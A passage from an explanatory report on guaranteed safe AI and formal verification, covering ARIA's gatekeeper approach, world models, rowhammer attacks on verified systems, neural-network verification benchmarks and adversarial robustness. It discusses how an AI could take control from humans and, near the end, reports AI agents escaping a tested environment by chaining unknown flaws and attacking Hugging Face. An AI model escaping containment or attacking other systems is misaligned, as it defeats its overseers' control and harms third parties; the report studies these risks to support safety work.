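A national grid has far more components, and its operators must correct some imbalances within seconds. An AI system might have to search a long time for a suitable reserve rule. But engineers understand how generators, cables and batteries work and can measure them. Dalrymple wanted early applications to have well-understood, measurable components like these, so that the main difficulty would be their number.

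### Why "do not help cause a pandemic" is different

For a chatbot that answers questions about biology, the specification might be "do not help cause a pandemic". The world model would have to calculate the probability that a given answer, such as advice on growing a virus in the laboratory, contributes to a pandemic. No existing model covers everything that this probability depends on: who is asking, what they already know, what equipment they have, how the virus would behave in people and how governments would respond.

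Making the model more cautious doesn't solve the problem. On the island, preparing for 110 MW of demand used some extra fuel. But if the biology model allows for any user being a skilled terrorist, almost every useful answer could lead to a pandemic in some scenario, and only a chatbot that refuses to discuss biology will pass. If the model instead assigns a probability that a user is a skilled terrorist, the guarantee depends on how accurate that guess is.

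Dalrymple lists epidemiology among possible applications, especially for comparing interventions. Epidemiologists' models of how diseases spread can help a government decide whether to close schools once a disease is circulating, but they cannot trace an outbreak back to a paragraph of laboratory advice.

Part of the danger can still be isolated and handled formally. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Given a list of forbidden sequences, the machine only has to compare strings of letters, which is as easy to specify as a payment limit. They also sketch a system that would reject any sequence that could be used to produce a pathogen. That system would need a world model of "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which biologists only partly understand. Even a perfect list would not stop someone from ordering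 harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers and joining them together.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI think most serious dangers are more like the pandemic than the grid. They believe formal methods can at best provide guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.

Proving what effects an AI system will have is difficult even within software, where the rules are exact. An AI agent might send a series of ordinary requests to another company's database and trigger a bug that nobody has discovered. A proof that the agent will never damage any other computer would require a model of every program it could reach, including the unknown bugs. Proofs about effects on cells or people would require models of things that are much harder to describe than databases.

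Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, replies that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter. It covers energies up to about 100 billion electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves fewer than ten. But nobody can calculate the behaviour of a cell from particle physics, so the theory alone doesn't provide a usable model. Scientists instead use separate approximations for different materials and processes, and use experiments to find out where each one works.

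Omohundro's better argument is that a proof does not have to simulate every detail. Suppose a weight of mass m is attached to a frictionless spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v. Its energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², stays constant. This proves that the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, without anyone having to calculate its path. The island's reserve rule works in a similar way. Such a quantity is hard to find, and nobody has found one that limits how a person will respond to a persuasive argument.

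Omohundro also points to bridges, which engineers build with great confidence from equations and design rules. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports using mathematical models, but bridge builders choose well-understood materials, add generous safety margins and face no opponent who searches their calculations for mistakes. Omohundro answers that engineers should also design AI infrastructure so that they can verify it. That is sensible for new equipment, but it doesn't make people or ecosystems easier to model.

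Dalrymple and colleagues would include the uncertainty in the world model, so that a less certain model gives a weaker guarantee. This works when somebody can estimate the uncertainty, as in the island example. For the biology chatbot, a realistic estimate might be so wide that the guarantee would be useless.

They also argue that an AI system could only take control from humans by carrying out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for that must be predictable enough for people to build good world models. But proving that a system is safe is harder than taking control, because the proof has to cover every way the system could do it, while the system needs only one that works and can try another if the first fails.

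Finally, they correctly observe that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is probably the strongest reason to write such models even when they are incomplete, but it doesn't justify attaching a precise probability to the result.

### Missing measurements

Even a perfect model needs accurate initial conditions. Critics point out that nobody can measure the state of every cell in a body or every belief in a population, and that small errors grow quickly in chaotic systems. An error that doubles every day is about 1,000 times larger after ten days and about a million times larger after twenty.

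ARIA's rule already handles the simplest version of this problem because it covers a set of starting conditions rather than one exact condition. If the island's charge reading could be wrong by half a megawatt-hour in either direction, the verifier can subtract that amount from every reading, and the proof still holds, though the island burns a little more fuel.

When errors grow fast, the set of possible outcomes soon includes nearly everything, and a proof can no longer cover them all. Dalrymple therefore wanted early applications to avoid systems that are very sensitive to their starting conditions. His run-time monitor also helps, since new measurements can replace old ones before the errors become large. But the monitor is useful only if the backup can still prevent the harm. This is possible on the island, because its generators can always be turned up, but not with a chatbot once somebody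 has read its answer.

### Harm without a definition

The third objection is that the specification needs a formal definition of harm, and nobody has one that covers medical advice, insults, pollution and lost jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this. They call harm a vague concept and say that in some cases people reasonably disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

One option is to specify something that usually goes along with harm and is easier to measure. For example, a hospital's AI system might have to keep readmissions low. But a powerful system could meet this target by making readmission difficult. A measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

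Another option is to learn the specification from human behaviour. Suppose a driver always slows down near a school that always has a police car outside. She may care about the children or fear a fine, and no amount of this data will show which. If she cares about the children but the system learns only to avoid fines, it would speed past the school once the police left. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that most sources of data leave this kind of ambiguity even when the supply is unlimited.

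Dalrymple's ARIA thesis formally defines harm for a narrower case. An injury counts as harm by an AI controller if it would not have happened had the controller done nothing, with all other unknown facts held the same. This usefully excludes accidents that would have happened anyway. But the definition also excludes a preventable blackout that a grid controller does nothing to stop, so the operator would need a separate requirement that the controller keep the power on.

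Dalrymple and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to write the specification for the whole system. Nobody can define exactly which camera images show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly easy to express in terms of positions and speeds. This works for physical safety, where people mostly agree on what went wrong, but it is much less useful for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers.

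Omohundro largely avoids the problem by choosing a smaller target. He wants to secure infrastructure against AI attacks, which requires no general definition of harm. One example is proving that a computer does not leak its cryptographic keys. To use the infrastructure, an AI system would have to prove that its request obeyed the rules. Critics answer that a hostile system could build its own equipment elsewhere, and Omohundro agrees that hidden AI systems could be a huge problem.

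### A valid proof on faulty memory

A world model can fail even when it describes a machine that people designed. One example is Rowhammer, the electrical disturbance between memory cells that Yudkowsky and Soares cite.

Suppose the island's gatekeeper stores the battery's charge in kilowatt-hours. The battery holds 4,000 kWh, and an attacker uses rowhammer to flip the binary digit worth 16,384, which changes the stored value to 20,384. The AI system then proposes cutting output to 50 MW. The verifier calculates that more than 15 MWh would remain after five minutes, which is above the required 12.5 MWh, and accepts the proposal. If demand is 110 MW, the battery has to supply 60 MW and is empty after four minutes.

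The proof is still correct, but it assumed an exact charge reading and the program received a false one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware, and they cite a 2019 review of rowhammer.

The attacker in this example has to run a program on the same memory chips as the gatekeeper. If the untrusted AI system shares those chips, it could carry out the attack itself, so the gatekeeper should have its own computer. The gatekeeper could also store each reading twice and stop if the copies differ. The proof would then assume that no attacker can change both copies in the same way between checks, which is weaker and safer than assuming perfect memory.

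Tegmark and Omohundro would build systems from simple components, each with a proof based on physics and a way to reveal tampering. This would remove many known weaknesses, but undiscovered physical effects would remain a worry.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA's programme was supposed to settle part of this argument by experiment. In its 2024 thesis, ARIA set out to refute three claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe AI system could not compete with an ordinary one, and that nobody would use it. To refute the second claim, ARIA planned to train a controller for an important complex system and show in simulation that, with proven safety limits, it still outperformed controllers without them.

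In June 2025 ARIA wanted one team to lead the machine-learning work, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). In November ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. The programme's leaders thought they would probably not choose any of the applicants. They had also seen the last four or five leading AI models improve at software research and development, and now expected many of the abilities they had planned to pay for to arrive anyway.

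That forecast was reasonable for finding proofs, as the AI-written security software described earlier suggests. It is less relevant to most of the objections, which are about whether people can write adequate world models.

ARIA then expanded its work on the languages and tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as programme director. In the second version of the thesis, in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the original aim was to show real economic benefits where safety or reliability is critical. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and the agency intends to turn its existing tools into open infrastructure.

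ARIA is also giving £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. These projects could make many computers harder to attack. But engineers design programs and chips to follow exact rules, which makes them much easier to model than power grids or people. Success would therefore provide little evidence about the first of the three claims, at least for systems that act on the wider world.

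### Mathematicians look for better definitions

In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who had won the Fields Medal that July, announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He is a co-founder and its scientific director. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute will develop methods for quantifying AI risks, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with developers of the most advanced models.

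The institute's first full research semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. The institute will hold seminars and form working groups like a university department, but it will sometimes skip peer review and publish its ideas as lecture notes or blog posts because Tsimerman sees the work as a race against improving AI.

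Tsimerman told Be Giant that researchers don't yet have the right ideas for building a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are used to working on problems in that state. He does not promise a proof that superintelligence will be safe. Much of his work interest is in what neural networks have learned and how they make decisions. *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) describes mathematics as critical to understanding the theoretical foundations of a technology precisely and rigorously. That kind of work could eventually give guaranteed safe AI better definitions for specifications and better reasons for trusting a probability.

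A second new organisation, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), takes cryptography as its model. Cryptographers replaced the vague word "secure" with exact definitions, each of which specifies what an attacker can do. RESI hopes to define safety objectives in the same way and find mechanisms that meet them. It also wants to prove which objectives are impossible to achieve under given assumptions. If a specification like "do not help cause a pandemic" were shown to be impossible in this sense, regulators could stop asking for proof that a system meets it and demand other safeguards.

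## What can be proved about a neural network itself

The proof about the payment program covers any request the agent might make, without examining the agent itself. Researchers can also prove statements about a network from its weights. They usually choose a set of inputs, such as every image that differs slightly from a given photograph, and prove that the output stays within a limit for all of them. This often works for networks with thousands of weights and sometimes for networks with millions, but nobody has published such a proof of a useful safety property for a whole frontier language model.

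### Three ways to bound a tiny network

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and two units. Each unit applies the operation max(0, z), which engineers call a ReLU. The output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and the specification is that y never exceeds 0.3.

The simplest method, interval propagation, replaces every number with a range and carries the ranges through the network:

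1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. After the ReLU, each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 0.4.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 0.3, because it doesn't account for the two units sharing their inputs. The first unit reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.1, and the second only when x₂ is −0.1, so they can't both reach 0.2 at once.

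Linear bound propagation keeps the inputs in the formula. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 0.1, which joins the two ends of its graph. Adding the lines for the two units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.1 = x₁ + 0.2

The x₂ terms cancel, and x₁ is at most 0.1, so y is at most 0.3. This proves the specification, whose limit is exactly 0.3.

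If the limit were 0.25, the straight lines would no longer be enough, and the verifier would have to consider which units are active, meaning that they pass on a positive number:

- **Both active:** y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 0.2.
- **Only the first active:** y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 0.2.
- **Only the second active:** y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2.
- **Neither active:** y = 0.

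The true maximum is therefore 0.2, and the network meets either limit.

Branch and bound combines the last two methods by splitting a case only when the straight lines leave it undecided. Suppose again that the limit is 0.25. If the first unit is inactive, it contributes nothing, and the line for the second unit shows that y is at most 0.2. That settles two of the four cases, so only the branch with an active first unit needs another split. In a large network, one good bound can remove billions of cases.

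### Why the number of cases can explode

Each additional unit can double the number of cases. Ten units can be active or inactive in up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 units in up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The verifier can handle many units without splitting them into active and inactive cases. If x₁ were between 0.3 and 0.5, both units in the tiny network would be active for every input, and the verifier could treat the network as a simple sum. Proofs are therefore easiest for a small set of inputs, where most units are either always active or always inactive. As the set grows, more units can be active for some inputs and inactive for others.

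In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a simple specification. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The connection becomes clearer if one writes a logic puzzle as a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "a or b or not c". The expression

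1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

equals 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise, so a single unit can check the condition. With one such unit for every condition, the sum of the expressions equals the number of conditions only if all of them hold. Two more units per variable can rule out in-between values such as 0.5. A verifier that works out whether the network can reach that sum has solved the puzzle.

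VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verifiers, includes 100 networks that encode puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four of the 13 competing tools solved all of them. NP-completeness is a reason not to expect a verifier that is fast on every network, but it doesn't show that any particular network is hard.

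### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

Katz and his colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks each have 300 units in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system picks the one with the lowest score. One specification is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

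The original checks took between a few seconds and several days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest, each tool had 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all 186 questions, proving that the specification held in 139 cases and finding a counterexample, a specific input that violates it, in the other 47. The winning tool needed about two seconds for many of the proofs.

The main track of the contest had 3,373 questions about networks of many kinds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It answered 3,164 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI tool Claude Code write it over two months. The contest has grown since 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen,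 Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of questions in the main track, compared with 24 sets in 2026.

The winner's results varied a lot between types of network. "Parameters" here means the weights and the constants added to them.

| Networks | Parameters | Specification | Proved | Counterexample | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice follows ten safety rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
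| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | The plan breaks physical limits by no more than a set tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all of the pixels don't change the answer | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't change the answer | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes don't change the answer | 0 | 36 | 9 |
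| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 of its range doesn't change the answer | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about it. VGG16 is nearly 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved everything asked about it. Some of the VGG16 questions involve a change to a single pixel, which leaves most units fixed. The team that proposed the vision transformers had also removed the images that a simple method could handle, so the remaining images are unusually hard.

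Most of the image questions are about certified robustness, a proof that the output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. One set concerns classifiers that recognise objects in a room while the camera moves. The winner answered 99 out of 100 of these questions, but the movement they cover can be as little as a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, points out that real images also change because of rain, fog or somebody altering the scene, and criticises the field's reliance on narrow, artificial attacks.

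A proof that an answer stays the same also doesn't show that the answer is correct. The two vision transformers classify only about 60% and 62% of their test images correctly.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include several such networks, which classify small photographs into ten categories. One classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly, and for 66.0% of the test images a verifier can also prove that the correct answer stays the same under any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. Another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classifies 57.2% correctly, and a verifier can prove the same guarantee over that larger range for 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly, so a company that needed the proofs would have to accept many more mistakes on unaltered images.

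### Whether to believe the verifier

Most neural-network verifiers report that a property holds without supplying a proof that a small, separate program like Lean's kernel could check. A bug in the verifier can therefore lead to a false guarantee. The contest's organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

For now they rely partly on disagreement between tools to catch wrong answers. If one tool reports a proof and another produces a valid counterexample, the first loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

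This check fails when nobody can find a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while the overall winner managed only 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but a program that printed "proved" every time could have got the same score, because the team that chose the questions had filtered out nearly all the images with known counterexamples. The team warns that the set may not reveal a faulty verifier. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the contest.

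Another set of questions includes hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, to address this. The tool NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this set, and the overall winner received one.

Rounding is also a problem because many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, whereas a computer chip rounds its results. The rounding can depend on the order of the additions, so a network that stays just below its limit in exact arithmetic might exceed it slightly on a real chip. The organisers test counterexamples with one fixed version of the software, which makes the contest fair, but they acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently elsewhere. A company that wants a reliable proof can leave a margin or use a verifier that accounts for rounding.

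### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer analysis. The developer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer as the output. This procedure is a new classifier, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the size or design of the network inside it.

Suppose the noise added to each input number follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy produces the most common answer, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the new classifier gives the same answer for every input closer than

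R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the formula gives

R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The formula works because moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap a lot, so the share of copies with each answer can't change much. After a move of 1.16, the leading answer's share could in the worst case fall from 99% to 50%, level with the runner-up's.

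This guarantee is statistical because the developer has to estimate pA from a limited number of runs. If 459 noisy copies all produce the same answer, the developer can state with 99% confidence that pA is at least 0.99. But about one such statement in 100 could be wrong by chance, so a developer who certified 1,000 inputs should allow for up to about ten false certificates. Even if 10,000 copies all agree, the same calculation gives a radius of only about 1.66.

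For a photograph, a radius of 1.16 is small. VGG16 takes 150,528 colour values as input. If each lies between 0 and 1, the guarantee covers changing a single value completely, or changing every value by about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. The company also has to use the smoothed classifier, which means running the network hundreds of times for each answer. For text, there is no obvious way to add a little noise to a word, so the developer needs another kind of randomness, such as deleting words, and a different formula.

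### What makes language models harder

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that checks only the model's answers may have to try every text. A feasible proof needs a set of texts with a simple structure, such as all texts that fit a certain pattern.

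Many researchers work instead with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent tokens or sentences. They prove that a property holds for every list close to the ones for a given text. Most of those lists don't correspond to any text. The proof also leaves out most real texts, because their embeddings aren't close enough to the ones it covers.

One set of VNN-COMP questions applies this to chatbot filters, which are networks with about 4,000 parameters. One filter recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence, found the smallest box that contained all their lists, and asked whether the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

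The winning verifier answered all 1,080 of these questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Some of the counterexamples may not match any real sentence. A proof doesn't cover a paraphrase whose summary falls outside the box, and it assumes that the larger language model works correctly.

The design of language models also makes them harder to verify. Most are transformers, which use an operation called attention to decide how much each token should influence the others. Attention multiplies numbers that depend on the same text, and simple bounding methods ignore that dependence. For example, if q lies between −1 and 1, then q × q lies between 0 and 1. Interval propagation treats the two factors as unrelated, so it gives a looser range of −1 to 1. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues derive tighter linear bounds for the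 products inside attention.

Small overestimates can also grow from layer to layer. Interval propagation gave a range for the tiny network that was twice as wide as necessary. If each of 60 layers doubled the overestimate, the final range would be about 10¹⁸ times too wide. So although interval propagation requires little enough computation to use on very large models, the range it gives may be too wide to be useful.

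The same can happen over long texts. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measures the largest change to one token's numbers that the method can certify. For two older designs, GRU and LSTM, the certified change typically shrank at least a thousandfold when the token was 128 steps back instead of one. For Mamba, a newer design, it typically kept at least a tenth of its size even at 1,024 steps. So developers can make later proofs much easier by choosing a suitable design before training.

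Memory limits the size of the networks that the better methods can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard tools must fit the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single processor. They adapt techniques for training large models to spread the work over several processors. This allows the methods to handle larger networks but doesn't make the bounds tighter.

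Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply more precise methods to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They try to certify that its attention heads, the components that each compute one pattern of attention, keep giving most weight to the same token when the embeddings change slightly. They believe they are the first to report end-to-end verification of a model with 124 million parameters. On a version with 355 million parameters, they certified 41% of the cases, while a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 91% might hold. Each text took about 45 minutes.

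The certified changes were only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantee doesn't cover replacing even one word. For deeper layers, the practical version of the method also estimates part of its error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. The researchers found no counterexample in 450 checks, which is good evidence but not a strict proof, because the estimate relies on samples.

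Leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 8,000 times as many as the smaller GPT-2 and over 10 million times as many as the vision transformers on which the contest's winner failed in 77 of 200 cases.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

Unlike branch and bound, mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues investigated whether knowing the algorithm could make proofs about a network shorter. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list and wrote proofs of how often the networks are right.

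A small network that takes a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them to find its exact accuracy. This counts as a proof, but a very long one, and each additional number in the list makes it 64 times longer.

A shorter proof can use the network's method, which is roughly to attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. The proof can then compare how strongly the network attends to the two numbers in a pair, and there are only 64², or 4,096, ordered pairs.

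This saving makes the result less precise. If a list contains 41 and 40, the network may divide its attention almost evenly between them, and the other two numbers may determine whether it answers correctly. A proof based only on pairs has to use the worst case for those other numbers, so it may count a whole group of lists as failures even though the network gets most of them right. The result is still a valid lower limit on accuracy, but it may be well below the true figure.

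Gross and his colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations led to tighter limits. Researchers can therefore use proofs to test explanations, because a wrong explanation of how a network works will not support a short proof with a tight limit.

The main obstacle was noise in the weights. An explanation describes a pattern, and the weights deviate from it in small ways that nobody can explain. Suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 terms, each off by 0.01 in one direction or the other. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about 1. A short proof that doesn't account for the directions has to allow for the worst case, an error of 100. Larger networks have far more of these terms, so a short proof about a frontier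 model could easily give a useless limit.

More recent work on real language models is less ambitious. Zhang and colleagues examined two attention heads in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had both described as detecting repeated words. In all 60 test sentences, they could certify that one head kept its focus under a very small change to the embeddings. They could certify this for the other head in only one sentence. A researcher who looked only at unmodified sentences might have treated the two heads as interchangeable.

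Another weakness of interpretability is that researchers often explain a simplified stand-in for part of the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. The stand-in shows features related to pathogens, but after a slight rewording of the request it shows features related to workplace culture. A safety inspector who relied on those features would stop the original request and allow the reworded one.

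Ladner and Althoff therefore prove an upper limit on how much a stand-in can differ from the part of the model it replaces, for all combinations of chosen synonyms. Training the stand-in with verification in mind reduced this limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even so, only two or three of its 20 strongest features could be proved to survive the synonyms. This was partly because replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's own prediction of the next token in 21% of cases.

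These limits apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff would like to follow a set of inputs through the whole model, but verifiers cannot yet handle that. Instead, the researchers build a new set at each layer from the values their example sentences produce there.

### What this means for frontier models

*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody can yet use quantitative or formal verification to give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. It adds that further research may change this. The document came out of a conference on AI safety research in Singapore in April 2025, attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries.

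Work published since then doesn't overturn that judgement. Researchers have extended some methods to GPT-2, but only for tiny changes to its inputs and with the qualifications described above. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still finds that the main formal techniques apply only to small networks, although it expects researchers will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

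That expectation is reasonable. Vibecheck shows that AI can already write a competitive verifier, and AI systems that settle famous mathematical problems may well find better bounds. But a faster verifier would still need a specification, and *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. The verifier would also need a suitable set of inputs to check. Nearly all of these proofs cover small changes to a given input, whereas a person who wants to misuse a chatbot can write anything.

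For now, the existing tools are more useful for small networks with a narrow task. Tegmark and colleagues suggest giving guarantees for some parts of a system, so that people have less left to control. Dalrymple's gatekeeper, for example, could run equipment with a small verified network. One set of VNN-COMP questions concerns a drone controller. The whole network to be verified, including a simple model of how the drone moves, has only 275 parameters. The winner answered all 80 questions about whether the controller keeps the drone stable, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. A verifier could check a controller like this before anyone switched it on, even if a language model that nobody can verify had designed it. But the proof would depend on how well the simple model describes a real drone.

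## What changes when someone is trying to make the system fail

An attacker can choose any input the system accepts and keep trying until one works, so a safety claim has to specify what the attacker can do.

### Inputs, budget and limits

Adversarial predictability means that a system's behaviour stays within stated limits for every input that an attacker of a stated kind can supply. A system f has this property if

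f(x) ∈ S, for every x in A that an attacker can produce with budget B

Here A is a class of inputs, S is the set of acceptable outputs, and B is the limit on the attacker's money, computing power or number of attempts. For the payment program, A contains every request the agent could send and S contains payments of at most $10,000. B makes no difference, because no request can produce a payment above that amount.

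Other systems are safe only against attackers with limited resources. Suppose the program also released larger payments to anyone who supplied a secret key of 128 random bits. The correct key is one of the possible inputs, so an attacker with unlimited guesses would eventually find it. An attacker limited to 10²⁰ guesses would have only about a 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ chance of finding it. A guarantee of this kind must therefore allow a small probability of failure.

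A guarantee that covers more inputs is more useful but harder to prove. As A grows, developers usually have to settle for a weaker promise about the output:

| Inputs covered (A) | Promise about the output (S) | Can anyone prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph, with each colour value changed by at most 1/255 | The label stays the same | Often, for small classifiers |
| Every photograph of the same road sign, in any weather | The label stays the same | No, because nobody has a formal description of these photographs |
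| Paraphrases of a question whose embeddings lie in a stated box | A small filter makes the same decision | Often, but some paraphrases fall outside the box |
| Every text of up to 1,000 tokens | A chatbot's answer gives no dangerous advice | No, because nobody has a formal definition of dangerous advice |
| Every text of up to 1,000 tokens | A chatbot's answer has at most 500 tokens | Yes, because ordinary software can cut the answer off |

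The main difficulty is the shape of the set of possible inputs, rather than its size. If each of the 150,528 colour values that VGG16 takes can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, a single photograph has about 10^71,800 versions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only about 10^4,700 texts of 1,000 tokens. But the altered photographs form a box, and a verifier can calculate bounds for the whole box at once. Texts have no such shape, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can leave it unchanged.

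Developers can also underestimate A. If the invoice agent reads email, anyone who knows its address can give it input.

### Rare failures and persistent attackers

Suppose one input in a million makes a system fail. A user who sends it 20 ordinary requests a day makes 7,300 requests in a year and has a 0.7% chance of seeing a failure. For an attacker who makes ten million independent attempts, the chance of finding at least one is

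1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995%

On average, the attacker finds ten.

To keep this attacker's chance of success below 1%, the developer would have to lower the failure rate to about one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure, and the result would apply only if attackers chose their inputs the same way the testers did.

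Real attackers can do better than independent guessing if they learn from their failures. A lock with six wheels of ten digits has a million combinations. A blind guesser might have to try them all, but if each wheel clicks at the correct digit, 60 attempts are enough. The operator can respond by limiting the number of attempts. If it closes an account after 100 suspicious requests, a blind attacker's chance of success falls to about one in 10,000. The limit stops working if the attacker can open thousands of accounts or practise on a private copy of the model.

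Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, used short computer programs to measure the difference between chance and attack. Of 2.2 million programs generated at random, about 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length.

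He then wrote programs to defeat particular checkers. Each program was meant to run its checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. Seven of the eight checkers were wrong at every time limit he tried. The eighth was always right because it ran the program for the full time allowed. So a test that works almost perfectly on random programs can be useless against a program designed to pass it.

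The attacker can also be an AI system, as in the OpenAI incident of July 2026. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI had tested and validated the environment its agents were running in, but the agents escaped by combining several flaws that nobody had known about. Around 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Superhuman Go programs

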